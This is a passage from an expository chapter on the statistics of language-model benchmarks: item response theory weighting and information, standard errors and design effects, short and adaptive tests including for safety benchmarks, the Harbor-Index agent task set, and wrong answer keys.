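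Large benchmarks also cause numerical problems in estimation. If every model gets an item right, the likelihood keeps rising as the item's difficulty falls, so the difficulty has no best value. Land and Bikel removed such items before fitting and kept the remaining difficulties between −2 and 2. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) tried a standard program, mirt, on six suites, and it failed to reach a solution on four. Their method worked on all six and was 41 to 86 times faster than the fastest alternative.

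Even a program that finishes may stop at a poor solution. Qu and colleagues fitted each suite 50 times from different random starting points. On five suites, the order of the abilities was practically the same each time. The sixth was MuSR, a set of 756 multi-step reasoning problems. On it, the correlation between some sets of runs averaged 0.92 with a standard deviation of 0.36. Since no correlation can exceed 1, a few of those runs must have produced a very different order.

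### The weight of a right answer

Scoring a new model on items that already have known curves is much easier, because its ability is the only unknown. This case also shows how much each right answer counts. Write yⱼ = 1 if the model gets item j right and yⱼ = 0 if it gets it wrong. If the answers are independent once ability is given, the logarithm of the likelihood is a sum over items:

log L(θ) = Σ [yⱼ log Pⱼ + (1 − yⱼ) log(1 − Pⱼ)]

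In the two-parameter model, log(Pⱼ/(1 − Pⱼ)) equals aⱼ(θ − bⱼ), so the sum becomes:

log L(θ) = θ Σ aⱼyⱼ − Σ aⱼbⱼyⱼ + Σ log(1 − Pⱼ)

The estimated ability is the θ that makes this expression largest. The middle term doesn't change with θ, and the last term contains no answers. The answers therefore affect the estimate only through Σ aⱼyⱼ, the sum of the discriminations of the items that the model got right. Setting the slope to zero gives the equation for the estimate:

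Σ aⱼyⱼ = Σ aⱼPⱼ(θ)

The right-hand side rises with θ, so a higher weighted sum always means a higher ability.

For example, a test might have four items of difficulty 0, two with discrimination a = 2 and two with a = 0.5. If model A gets only the first two right and model B only the last two, each has an accuracy of 50%. Their weighted sums are 4 and 1, and solving the equation gives an ability of about 0.86 for A and −0.86 for B. If all four discriminations were equal, the weighted sum would be proportional to the number of right answers, and the two models would have the same estimated ability.

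Ranking models by plain accuracy is equivalent to ranking them by two-parameter ability if all items discriminate equally. Jo and Wilson (2025) make the same point about benchmarks in general in *Position*, noting that averaging right answers treats every item as equally informative. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, reporting only an average is harmless if knowing which items a model answered correctly adds no information about its ability beyond knowing how many. When the probability of a correct answer depends only on θ − b, only the Rasch model meets this condition.

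Difficulty has no effect on an item's weight. If two models take the same test, a right answer to a hard item counts for no more than a right answer to an easy one with the same discrimination. When a model solves the hard item but misses the easy one, the first result is evidence of higher ability and the second is evidence of lower ability, and with this curve the two cancel exactly. Difficulty does matter when models take different tests, because it enters the right-hand side of the equation, so the same weighted sum on harder items gives a higher ability estimate.

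When models can guess the right answer, an item's weight is no longer fixed but depends on the model's ability. With a lower limit c, the weight becomes aσ/P, where σ is the value of the two-parameter curve. For a four-option item with a = 2, b = 0 and c = 0.25, the weight is about 1.9 for a model at θ = 1 but only 0.7 for one at θ = −1, because a right answer from the weaker model is more likely to be luck. A fixed weight for each item is therefore an approximation for a multiple-choice benchmark like MMLU.

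Takayama and Shimizu illustrate the weighting with MMLU's high school government and politics items. They plotted each model's estimated ability against the average probability it gave to the right answers. The points formed several curved bands, and the upper one consisted mostly of models derived from Mistral's. When they weighted the average by each item's discrimination, the bands nearly merged into a single curve. They rightly warn against concluding from this that the families no longer differ, because the equation for estimating ability forces the points onto such a curve.

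### Item information

The weight a is the same for every model that takes the test, but an item's usefulness is not. Its information measures how much it narrows down the ability of a particular model:

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

The slope of the log-likelihood, Σ aⱼ(yⱼ − Pⱼ), falls as ability θ increases. Each item contributes aⱼ²Pⱼ(1 − Pⱼ) to the rate of this fall, and that contribution is the item's information. The faster the slope falls, the sharper the peak of the likelihood, and the fewer abilities are compatible with the answers. The standard error of the estimated ability is 1 divided by the square root of the items' total information.

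The factor P(1 − P) is largest at P = 50% and close to zero when the outcome is nearly certain. If people can predict an answer, they learn little from seeing it. Here are some values for a model with θ = 1.

| Item | Chance of a right answer | Information |
|---|---|---|
| a = 2, b = 1 | 50% | 1.00 |
| a = 2, b = 0 | 88% | 0.42 |
| a = 2, b = 3 | 1.8% | 0.07 |
| a = 0.5, b = 1 | 50% | 0.06 |
| a = 4, b = 3 | 0.03% | 0.005 |

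The item that is one unit too easy (b = 0) is about six times as informative as the one that is two units too hard (b = 3). A standard error of 0.2 requires a total information of 25, which takes 25 items like the one in the top row, 60 with b = 0, or 354 with b = 3. Adaptive tests reduce the number of items needed by matching each new item to the ability estimated so far.

Items with very high discrimination are useful only over a narrow range of ability. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) shows that in the two-parameter model, the area under an item's information curve equals its discrimination, a. Doubling a doubles this area, but makes the peak four times as high and half as wide. Raising the discrimination of the item with b = 3 from 2 to 4 therefore makes it less informative about the model at θ = 1.

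Guessing reduces the information from hard items most. If the item with a = 2 and b = 3 has four options and a lower limit of 0.25, the information it gives about this model falls from 0.07 to about 0.004. The model would get it right 26% of the time, nearly always by luck. For the item with b = 0, the information falls only from 0.42 to 0.30. A benchmark builder who adds very hard multiple-choice questions therefore learns almost nothing from them about models that can't yet answer them.

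### Where accuracy and IRT rank models differently

In May 2026, Qu and colleagues examined how far real benchmarks depart from equal discrimination. They used records of 2,211 models evaluated on the Open LLM Leaderboard between June and December 2024. The leaderboard's six suites ranged from 541 items in IFEval, a test of following instructions, to 12,032 in MMLU-Pro. The researchers also used MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems answered by 140 models.

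For each suite they fitted the two-parameter model, then calculated the rank correlation between estimated ability and accuracy and the coefficient of variation of the discriminations. This coefficient is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and would be 0 if all items discriminated equally. The more the discriminations varied, the less the rankings by ability and by accuracy agreed, both for all models and for the top 20% by accuracy.

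Qu and colleagues then compared individual models' positions when ranked by accuracy and by ability in three suites, using the top 30 models on MATH, the top 50 on MMLU-Pro and the top 90 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Both the variation in discrimination and the difference between the rankings were smallest in MATH and largest in GPQA. Even on MATH, Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B rose substantially when ranked by ability instead of accuracy. They suggest that accuracy may underestimate these two models.

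Part of the general pattern follows from the algebra, since the rankings would have to agree if all items had equal discrimination. More usefully, the study shows that discrimination varies enough in real suites to change the ranks of models near the top. But it compares only seven suites, and its three detailed comparisons cover different numbers of models, so the amount of reordering they show isn't strictly comparable.

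Guessing could also help explain why GPQA and MMLU-Pro diverge more than MATH. Both are multiple-choice tests, with four options in GPQA and typically ten in MMLU-Pro, but the equation that Qu and colleagues fitted has no lower limit to account for guessing. Lucky answers from weak models flatten the fitted curve of a hard item, which lowers its estimated discrimination. Some of the measured variation may therefore not reflect real differences between items.

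The study also doesn't establish that the IRT ranking is the better one. That would take an outside standard, such as how well the models later do on other mathematics. Qu and colleagues do offer some support for the fitted numbers. On MATH-500, the estimated difficulties generally rose with the five human-assigned levels, although level 1 in geometry and level 3 in intermediate algebra were exceptions. Estimated abilities were also higher for newer and larger models, but plain accuracy would probably show the same trend, so this trend is weak support for preferring one ranking to the other.

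### Testing the assumptions

All these results depend on a single ability being enough to explain the answers. Takayama and Shimizu checked this within MMLU subjects by looking for common components in the correlations between items. In high school psychology, the largest component explained 64% of the variance and was almost 13 times as large as the next. In abstract algebra, it explained 26% and was only 1.7 times as large. So one ability is a reasonable summary of the psychology answers but a doubtful one for algebra. *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (Shang, Tang and He, 2026) found that a version of IRT with several abilities ranked models on new questions better than a Rasch model did, though it transferred unevenly between kinds of task.

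The likelihood also multiplies the cells together, which is correct only if answers are independent given ability. Under this condition, called local independence, answers to two items can go together only because strong models tend to do well on both and weak models badly on both. The condition can fail even though language models usually keep no memory from one item to the next. For example, a model that misunderstands a passage may miss all ten questions about it.

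The fit would treat those ten misses as ten separate pieces of evidence. If a benchmark contained five copies of every item, the calculated information would be five times too high and the standard error less than half what it should be. The usual check, Yen's Q3, subtracts the predicted probability from each answer and tests whether the remainders are correlated. *CalibratedRubric* recommends this check but had not yet carried it out.

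Jo and Wilson think AI systems routinely violate independence. A model's answers can shift with wording, formatting, the system prompt and other settings, and these shifts are systematic rather than random. A benchmark usually contains only one wording of each question, so the fitted difficulty reflects both the question and its wording. Rewording the items and rerunning the test would separate the two effects, but it would require more queries.

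The most common difficulty in practice is that AI benchmarks have few test takers and many questions, whereas human exams have thousands of candidates and perhaps fifty questions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, another chapter of the textbook, lists a response matrix for MMLU-Pro with 48 models and 12,257 items. It also lists one for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, with 19 models and 1,792 items, so each item's curve has to be estimated from 19 answers.

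In simulations by Qu and colleagues, adding items improved the estimates of the models' abilities but hardly improved the item estimates, which needed more models. Takayama and Shimizu found that the uncertainty of the item estimates falls with the square root of the number of models, so halving it takes four times as many models. Asking the same model again reduces the noise in its own answers but doesn't count as testing another model.

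Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested the consequences in 18,000 simulated conditions based on six widely used benchmarks. They found that traditional fitting methods can become unworkable on large benchmarks. Faster methods can handle the size, but can give unreliable item estimates and rankings when there are few models or when the models' abilities are skewed or clustered. *Model or Scaffold?* reports their finding that 30 test takers are too few to recover item properties well, and follows their advice for checking one's own data. The researcher treats the fitted values as true, uses them to generate an artificial matrix of the same size, fits that matrix in the same way and checks whether the new estimates match the original values. This check takes little effort, and a paper that reports discriminations from a few dozen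 models should include it.

A long list of models can contain few independent ones, because many open-weight models are slightly altered versions of the same original and make nearly the same mistakes. A hundred of them count as a hundred test takers in the matrix but supply much less evidence than a hundred independent models would. If one family makes up a large part of the list, the fitted ability may partly reflect resemblance to that family. Land and Bikel chose their 114 models so that the right and wrong answers of any two correlated below 0.8. Such a limit is a compromise, since a strict one may also exclude strong models that agree only because both are usually right.

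A new model that is much stronger than those used for fitting causes a different problem. If it gets every item right, the likelihood keeps rising with θ, and the reported ability depends on the limit or prior the researcher chose. If the model has θ = 4 and the items have a = 2 and b = 0, each item has an information of about 0.0013, so a thousand of them provide little more information than one item of suitable difficulty. The items that could measure such a model are those that all the earlier models missed. Researchers may have removed these before fitting, and if they kept them, their difficulty estimates are very uncertain. The 2,211 models in the study by Qu and colleagues date from 2024 or earlier, so the study's item estimates would be a poor basis for ranking the best models of late 2026.

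### Using answer probabilities as well as right answers

One way to deal with the shortage of models is to get more information from each answer. On a multiple-choice question, many language models assign a probability to each option. A model that gives the right option 51% and one that gives it 99% both receive a 1 in an ordinary response matrix. In November 2026, Takayama and Shimizu proposed fractional-response IRT, which uses the probabilities where they are available and ones and zeros where they are not.

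In the weighted-sum equation, the answer yⱼ is replaced by qⱼ, the probability that the model assigns to the right option. The estimate still makes sense as long as qⱼ has the same expected value as yⱼ, namely Pⱼ, for a model of the same ability. For a given mean, a number between 0 and 1 never varies more than one that can only be 0 or 1, and it usually varies less, so each probability can give a more precise estimate of an item's curve than a single right or wrong answer.

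In their simulations, Takayama and Shimizu started with 100 models that had only right and wrong answers. Adding 50 models with probabilities reduced the errors in the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 without them. When they instead started with 100 probability models and added a few with only right and wrong answers, the item estimates at first got worse, because the method gives noisy and precise records the same weight. The size of the gain depends on how noisy the probabilities are, and they chose that noise level for the simulation rather than measuring it.

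They then combined MMLU probabilities from the Open LLM Leaderboard with right-or-wrong scores from HELM. The combined data cover 6,544 model entries, including 57 that appear only in HELM, so early versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet could be placed on the same scale as thousands of open-weight models.

For the 22 models that appear in both sources, however, the HELM records tended to give higher abilities. The two kinds of record don't have the same expected value in practice. If a model assigns the right option a probability of 0.6 on every question and always chooses the most probable option, its average probability is 0.6 but its accuracy is 100%. When Takayama and Shimizu converted the leaderboard's probabilities into right and wrong answers, most of the overall gap disappeared. Differences between the two testing procedures may account for some of the rest.

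The proposal makes more models comparable and can sharpen the item curves, provided that the procedures match. It doesn't address closely related models or a missing second ability. It is also less useful for frontier models, because some companies don't release answer probabilities and many recent models reason at length before answering, so there is no simple probability to record for each option.

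### Agreement between items is not validity

An item's discrimination measures its agreement with the rest of the benchmark, not its quality. The fit estimates ability from the items themselves, so high discrimination means that models which do well on the rest of the benchmark tend to get this item right. Items can therefore have high discrimination even when they all measure the wrong thing. In the Stanford AIMS Lab's example of the coding benchmark that rewards remembering a tutorial site, almost every item would have high discrimination. A few original problems added to the set might well have low discrimination, and a score weighted by discrimination would then give the least weight to the only items that test programming.

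An item can also have low discrimination because of the models tested. Takayama and Shimizu found mean discriminations of 1.93 in high school government and politics and 0.16 in high school mathematics, where 121 of 270 items had a discrimination of zero. The mathematics items were also among the hardest. If few of the models could do the mathematics, most correct answers were guesses, and no item could have separated the models well. Deleting every item with zero discrimination would remove nearly half of high school mathematics from MMLU, although those items might have separated stronger models well.

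There is some evidence that IRT can pick out useful items. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of it to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks and found significant and varied weaknesses in how well they measure. The paper also used its estimates to build smaller benchmarks that agreed better with human preferences. Human preferences are the right kind of test because they did not come from the response matrix, although people don't always prefer the correct answer.

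## How many items a score needs

Zhou and colleagues matched human preferences better with fewer items, so a benchmark's size is not a reliable sign of its validity. But a score based on more items would typically change less if the builders had collected different questions of the same kind.

Suppose a model would get a share p of all such questions right, and a benchmark contains a random n of them. Each answer has a variance of p(1 − p). If the answers are independent, their average has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The standard error, or typical distance between the score and p, is the square root of that:

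SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 5 points with 100 items and about 0.4 points with MMLU's 14,042. About 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of the true accuracy, so a model would usually score between 40% and 60% on the 100-item test and between 49% and 51% on MMLU. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items. Going from 100 items to 400 reduces it by 2.5 points, but going from 3,500 to 14,000 reduces it by only 0.4.

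Two models that take the same test also share some of their luck, since an unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, give the variance of the difference between scores A and B:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2ρ√(Var(A)Var(B))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two scores. If each score has a standard error of 5 points, the standard error of their difference is 7.1 points when ρ = 0 and 5 points when ρ = 0.5.

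When tasks count equally, the total number of items can be a misleading guide to a score's precision. Longjohn and colleagues give an example with two hypothetical models and three tasks of 200, 10,000 and 20,000 items. The models do equally well on the two large tasks, but on the small one model A gets 100 items right and model B gets 115. The researchers estimate the uncertainty with the bootstrap, which many times over redraws each task's items at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the average. The resulting 95% interval for A's score minus B's runs from −5.9 to +1.0 points. Because that range includes zero, it is unclear which model is better, even with 30,200 items. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200-item task, which makes up a third of the score.

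### Items that come in groups

The standard error formula assumes that answers are independent. Paquin and Jain point out that MMLU's items were written in subject blocks, and that items in a block share a topic, source and format. A model that is weak in chemistry will miss many of the chemistry items, so the hundredth chemistry question adds less information than the first.

Suppose a benchmark has equal groups of m items, and the answers to any two items in the same group have a correlation of ρ. Each item then adds its own variance to the total and also its covariance with the m − 1 other items in its group. The variance of the score becomes:

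Var(score) = [p(1 − p)/n] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Statisticians call the second bracket the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the number of independent items that would carry the same information. If MMLU had 57 subjects of equal size, m would be about 246. With ρ = 0.1, the design effect would be 25.5, so the 14,042 items would carry about as much information as 550 independent ones. The standard error at 50% accuracy would then be 2.1 points instead of 0.4.

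The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration. For a model that averages 50%, it would mean that accuracy varies between subjects with a standard deviation of about 16 points, which is plausible given how much GPT-3's results varied between subjects. MMLU's subjects also differ greatly in size, which increases the error of the item average. With professional law and moral scenarios at their real sizes, the same correlation leaves the equivalent of at most 340 independent items and an error of at least 2.7 points. Paquin and Jain write that the effective sample is closer to 57 than to 14,042. If the subjects were equal in size, that would be true for any correlation above about 0.004.

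Adding items to the same subjects soon stops helping. As the number of items per subject grows, the effective number of items approaches a limit of 570, the number of subjects divided by ρ. MMLU is already close to this limit. Ten items from each subject, or 570 in all, would be equivalent to 300 independent items and give an error of 2.9 points. A builder could therefore drop 96% of the items and raise the error by less than a point. To reduce the error substantially, the builder would have to add subjects.

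The error to use depends on the claim. An error of 0.4 points applies to estimates of how a model would do on new questions from the same 57 subjects. A claim about academic knowledge in general treats those subjects as a sample and needs the larger figure, because the model might have done better or worse on other subjects.

Both calculations assume that the builder selected questions or subjects fairly. If the selection is biased, the expected squared error has two parts:

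expected squared error = bias² + SE²

Only the second part shrinks as items are added. The earlier model gets 90% of recall items and 40% of multi-step items right, so it should score 65% if the intended mixture is half and half. If the builder makes recall items 80% of the test because they are easier to collect, the model will score 80% on average. The typical error is 15.5 points with 100 items and still 15.0 with 14,042, so the larger test mainly narrows the interval around the wrong number. Reweighting would correct this score because the test includes both kinds of item, but it can't make up for a kind that the builder left out.

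### Building a short test

Running a large benchmark takes a lot of computing time. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) reports that one model with 176 billion parameters needed 4,200 GPU hours to complete HELM. Developers want to test a model repeatedly during training, which multiplies the time needed, so they try to estimate the full score from a small part of the benchmark.

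The simplest short test is a random subset, perhaps with the same number of items from each task. It needs no data from earlier models, and the formulas above give its error. Other methods start from a response matrix of models already evaluated on the full benchmark. Anchor Points groups items that the same models tend to get right and keeps one representative from each group. If a group contains 300 items, its representative counts 300 times. An IRT method instead keeps items that are highly informative at different levels of ability.

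A developer then has to estimate the full score from the few answers. They could use a weighted average, or a regression that learns from the earlier models how answers to the chosen items relate to full scores. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, select items that are strongly related to the full score but only weakly related to one another. They also improved older methods, including Anchor Points, just by adding a regression at the end.

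*tinyBenchmarks*, by Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, cut MMLU to 100 items using item response theory (IRT), clustering and records of 395 models. It reports an average error of under 2 points. For a model that scores 50%, a plain average of 100 random items would be off by about 4 points, so random sampling would need roughly 400 items to do as well.

In *metabench*, Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024) compressed six benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, using data from more than 5,000 models. They first removed items that nearly every model got right, items whose scores hardly varied between models, and items that had almost no correlation with the total score. From the rest, they drew 10,000 random sets of 350 items per benchmark and kept the set that best predicted the full score. They then fitted IRT curves to those items, divided the range of abilities into bands and took the most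 informative item in each band. This left 739 of 28,632 items, or 2.6%.

In that first version, the estimates missed the individual benchmark scores by 1.5 points and the overall average by 0.8. These are root mean square errors, which give large misses extra weight. Kipnis and colleagues reported errors of 1.24 and 0.58 points for the final version.

Much of this success comes from redundancy in the benchmarks. In the first version, the best of 10,000 random selections of the same size predicted the overall average to within 0.92 points, compared with 0.81 for the IRT selection. The estimates also use all six short tests, so a predicted MMLU score depends partly on the model's answers to grade-school mathematics problems. This makes the predicted score more accurate for typical models but harder to interpret, because a model could raise it without answering any MMLU item better.

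### How an adaptive test picks the next item

A fixed short test must include easy items for weak models and hard ones for strong models, so each model answers some items that reveal little about its ability. Hofmann (2025), in *Fluid language model benchmarking*, compares this to giving elementary-school pupils and college students the same exam. An adaptive test starts with an item of average difficulty, estimates the model's ability from the answer, and then picks the remaining item that is most informative at that ability level. It repeats this until it reaches a set number of items or the standard error is small enough.

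For example, suppose every item has a discrimination of 2, items of all difficulties are available, and the initial assumption is a bell curve of abilities with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first item has difficulty 0. If the model gets it right, the estimate rises to 0.52, so the next item has difficulty 0.52. Another right answer raises the estimate to 0.91, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.17. The steps get smaller as answers accumulate. A model that takes such a test will get about half the items right however strong it is, so the percentage correct doesn't measure its ability, and the score has to be the estimate.

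In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied this to the same six benchmarks as *metabench*. They fitted two-parameter curves to the answers of 102 models, then tested 61 to 94 versions of each of six other models, saved during training. To check validity, they used a model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that is supposed to measure the same ability. ARC Challenge (science questions) and MMLU are one such pair.

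With 10 items, the predicted rank was off by 20.0 places using accuracy on random items, 14.1 using IRT scores on random items, and 10.1 using the adaptive test. With 500 items, the errors were 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3 places, so careful selection mattered much less. On MMLU, the adaptive test did better than a random sample fifty times as large.

The adaptive test was also steadier from one saved version to the next. With 100 items, its fluctuation measured 6.1, compared with 19.8 for accuracy on random items and 30.5 for the *tinyBenchmarks* subset. A developer tracking a training run with that subset would therefore see more meaningless ups and downs than with random items. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that IRT scoring accounts for most of the gain in validity and adaptive selection for most of the gain in steadiness.

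Wrong answer keys often lower an item's discrimination, so the adaptive test rarely chose items with known errors. A test of 100 MMLU items contained 0.01 such items on average, compared with 0.75 in a random selection. The number of items needed varied during training. The researchers stopped one model's test as soon as the error in its score was smaller than the typical gap between neighbours on a leaderboard. This took about 20 items early in training and over 80 midway through.

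These results come from models in training that resembled the 102 used for fitting. A much stronger model would soon reach the items that none of the 102 solved, and the test can't choose sensibly among those. Hofmann and colleagues recommend refitting the curves regularly with new models, so someone still has to run the full benchmark from time to time.

### Short tests of safety

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tried the adaptive method on six safety benchmarks. Here, a safe answer counts as 1, and ability means a tendency to respond safely. They held out ten models at a time, fitted the curves to the others, and measured how well the short test reproduced the ten models' ranking on the full benchmark. The table gives the number of items at which the adaptive test first reached a rank correlation of 0.90, and each method's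 correlation at that length.

| Benchmark | All items | Items used | Adaptive test | Random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 (not reached) | 0.82 | 0.97 |

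Where the adaptive test reached the target, it saved 80% to 99.9% of the items. Spagliardi and colleagues also built fixed subsets that any model can take, and the best IRT version of these saved almost as many.

The largest saving depends less on how items are selected than it seems to. On AIR-Bench, which consists of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, 38 random items gave a correlation of 0.93, a saving of 99.3% without any IRT. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, random items reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while the adaptive test had not reached it with 3,000. This is probably because only 19 models were available to fit each SafetyBench item's curve. An adaptive test always picks the items with the highest estimated information, so it favours those whose discrimination the fit overestimated by chance.

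A rank correlation of 0.90 among ten models can also occur despite important mistakes in the ranking. If the safest model falls to fourth place and the three behind it each move up one, the correlation is still 0.93. If every model swaps places with a neighbour, it is 0.94.

### Predicting the scores of stronger models

Developers most need a test for a new model that may be better than all earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues examined how well short tests work in this case. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with full results for at least 84 models. In one experiment, they fitted each method to a random three quarters of the models and predicted the scores of the rest. In another, they fitted the methods to the weaker half of the models and predicted the scores of the top 30%. The table shows the average error in percentage points for four of the methods.

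| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Similar models, 200 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of random items | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random items with regression | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| IRT method from *tinyBenchmarks* | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Corrected prediction | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

For similar models, adding a regression to random items reduced the error by more than a third, and choosing the best of 10,000 random selections helped only slightly more. For stronger models, the same regression nearly tripled the error. The regression pulls its predictions toward the scores it was fitted to, which all came from weaker models. Using four times as many items barely helped, as one would expect if the error is mostly bias.

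The IRT method from *tinyBenchmarks* did much better than the regression, but it lost its advantage over a plain average. Only the corrected prediction still beat that average for stronger models, and its advantage had nearly disappeared at 200 items. This method uses earlier models' answers to predict the new model's answers to the items it wasn't asked, then adjusts the result by the prediction errors on the items it did answer. Poor predictions therefore make the result less precise but don't bias it.

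Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method beats a random sample twice as large, even among similar models. Their averages support this for stronger models but not fully for similar ones, where estimates were off by 3.3 points on average with 100 random items and by 2.9 with 50 random items and a regression. So the methods do reduce the number of items needed for similar models. The evidence against relying on them is much stronger for a model that sets a new record.

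*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts scores on whole benchmarks instead of items, and its method has a similar limit. The paper finds that two underlying patterns explain most of the variation in models' scores across many public benchmarks, and it fills in missing scores from a few known ones. The method isn't reliable for a model whose score profile is unlike any other in the data. A developer may learn this only after running the benchmarks that the method was meant to replace.

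It is difficult to rank models of similar ability with a short test, even when the models are familiar. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) measured how far apart two models must be on the full benchmark for a short test to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time. With 10 items, no method of choosing items achieved this for models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro. Reliable comparisons of fairly similar models often took 250 items, and at that size random sampling was about as good as the specialized methods. With 25 items, 51% of comparisons among instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters were unlikely to be correct, and developers often choose between models of the same size.

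### Rare failures and missing topics

All these studies examine whether a short test reproduces a score or a ranking. Users of a safety test often need to know something else, such as whether a model sometimes gives dangerous instructions. Suppose a model fails on 1% of prompts. A full run of AIR-Bench would contain about 57 failures. A random selection of 38 prompts would contain no failures 68% of the time, even though selections of this size rank models well. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure would require 299 random prompts.

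Selecting items for their ability to rank models can make this worse. Before building fixed subsets, Spagliardi and colleagues dropped items whose answers hardly varied between models. With the numbers of models they had, this rule removes exactly the items on which all the models used for fitting behaved alike. Such an item can't help rank those models, but if they all refused to give instructions for a weapon and a new model complies, the discarded item would have shown the most important fact about the new model.

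A short test can also omit whole topics. AIR-Bench divides its prompts into 314 kinds of risk, and a six-prompt test leaves out almost all of them. Spagliardi and colleagues note that a model may refuse direct requests for harmful help and still be vulnerable to instructions hidden in a document. If a short test omits one of these two risks, a good overall correlation among past models is no evidence about a new model that handles the two differently. A 100-item version of MMLU has fewer than two items per subject on average, so it can't provide usable subject scores.

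### Harbor-Index, a short test that people checked

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, shortened a collection of benchmarks to create a small set of hard, varied tasks for AI agents, which are models that use tools and work through many steps. They began with 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks and ran eight models on them, which cost more than $300,000 in computing.

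To select the tasks, they used the results of three leading models. Each model had tried every task three times with each of two harnesses (the software through which a model uses tools), making 18 attempts per task. They kept the tasks with a success rate of at most 33%, which left 1,311. An AI auditor then checked whether each task's scoring matched its instructions and whether it was hard for a good reason, such as demanding reasoning, and kept 307. Fourteen human reviewers passed just over 110 of these, from which three senior reviewers chose 100. At least two senior reviewers then examined each of the 100, including records of what agents had done, and repaired or dropped faulty tasks, which left 82 tasks from 29 benchmarks.

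The human reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest candidates as broken. In one programming task, a correct solution failed because the tests required exact log messages that the instructions never mentioned. Choosing tasks only for their low success rates would have given the subset a larger share of such tasks than the full benchmark, a share that random selection would have roughly preserved.

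Shi and colleagues tested nine models on the final set. GPT-5.5 came first with 28.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 came second with 20.7%, a difference of six tasks. With 82 independent tasks, each score has a standard error of 4 to 5 points, and each agent attempted each task only once. The lead is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is better at tasks of this kind.

The selection also affects what the scores mean. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 13.4%, was one of the three models whose failures determined which tasks stayed in, so the filter worked against it more directly than against models that took no part. And because the easy tasks are gone, a new agent could start failing at routine work without its score changing. Harbor-Index is best understood as a new test of hard agent tasks, not as an estimate of the results on all 6,627.

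### Cheaper or clearer

Using fewer items usually only reduces the compute needed to produce a score. A short test that predicts an MMLU score inherits MMLU's weights and gaps, and also relies on the new model resembling earlier ones. Adaptive tests can also give steadier results than a much larger random sample, but they score ability on a scale defined by earlier models, which is harder to explain than a percentage.

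A small benchmark can be clearer if people use the savings to examine it. Senior reviewers could study 100 agent tasks one by one, along with the agents' attempts, which would have been difficult with 6,627. Anyone who questions a result on Harbor-Index can read all 82 tasks. A few hundred random items, spread across the subjects, are a sensible default for estimating an existing score. They need no fitted model, their error is easy to calculate, and they work as well for a record-breaking model as for an ordinary one. A safety test that has to find rare failures should keep the full set.

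## Finding wrong answer keys and broken items

Keeping the full set also means keeping its mistakes. Builders of large benchmarks rarely catch them all, because rereading every item takes too long. At five minutes per question, one person would need about 1,170 hours to check MMLU's test set, and would have to know enough chemistry, law and philosophy to judge the answers. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, 2025), a Stanford paper, gives this effort as the reason builders rarely revise benchmarks after release. Some faults aren't visible in the question or the key. For example, the paper mentions a scoring program that expects "4" and marks "4.00" as wrong, which a reviewer would notice only by reading the models' answers.

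Later benchmarks copy the errors. Land and Bikel traced one error through three benchmarks. In a calculus problem from SciBench, a set of college-level science problems, a hawk drops its prey and the solver must calculate how far the prey travels before it hits the ground. The correct answer is 209.1 metres. When the problem became a ten-option question in MMLU-Pro, 198.7 metres was marked as correct, although 209.1 was among the options. JudgeBench, which tests whether models can tell good answers from bad ones, took the item from MMLU-Pro. In its version, models must choose between answers of 198.7 and 202.7, and they get credit for choosing 198.7.

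### How wrong keys change scores and ranks

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and the answer key is wrong for 50 of them. A model that answers every question correctly scores 95%. Models A and B are slightly weaker, and on each of the 50 faulty items, each model gives either the correct answer or the wrong answer listed in the key.

| Model | Matches with the 950 correct keys | Matches with the 50 wrong keys | Reported score | Score after repairing the keys |
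|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 950 | 0 | 95.0% | 100% |
| A | 930 | 5 | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| B | 920 | 20 | 94.0% | 95.0% |

B leads by half a point, but A is really ahead by 2.5 points. If e is the share of wrong keys, p the share of correct keys that a model matches, and q the share of wrong keys that it matches, then:

reported score = (1 − e)p + eq

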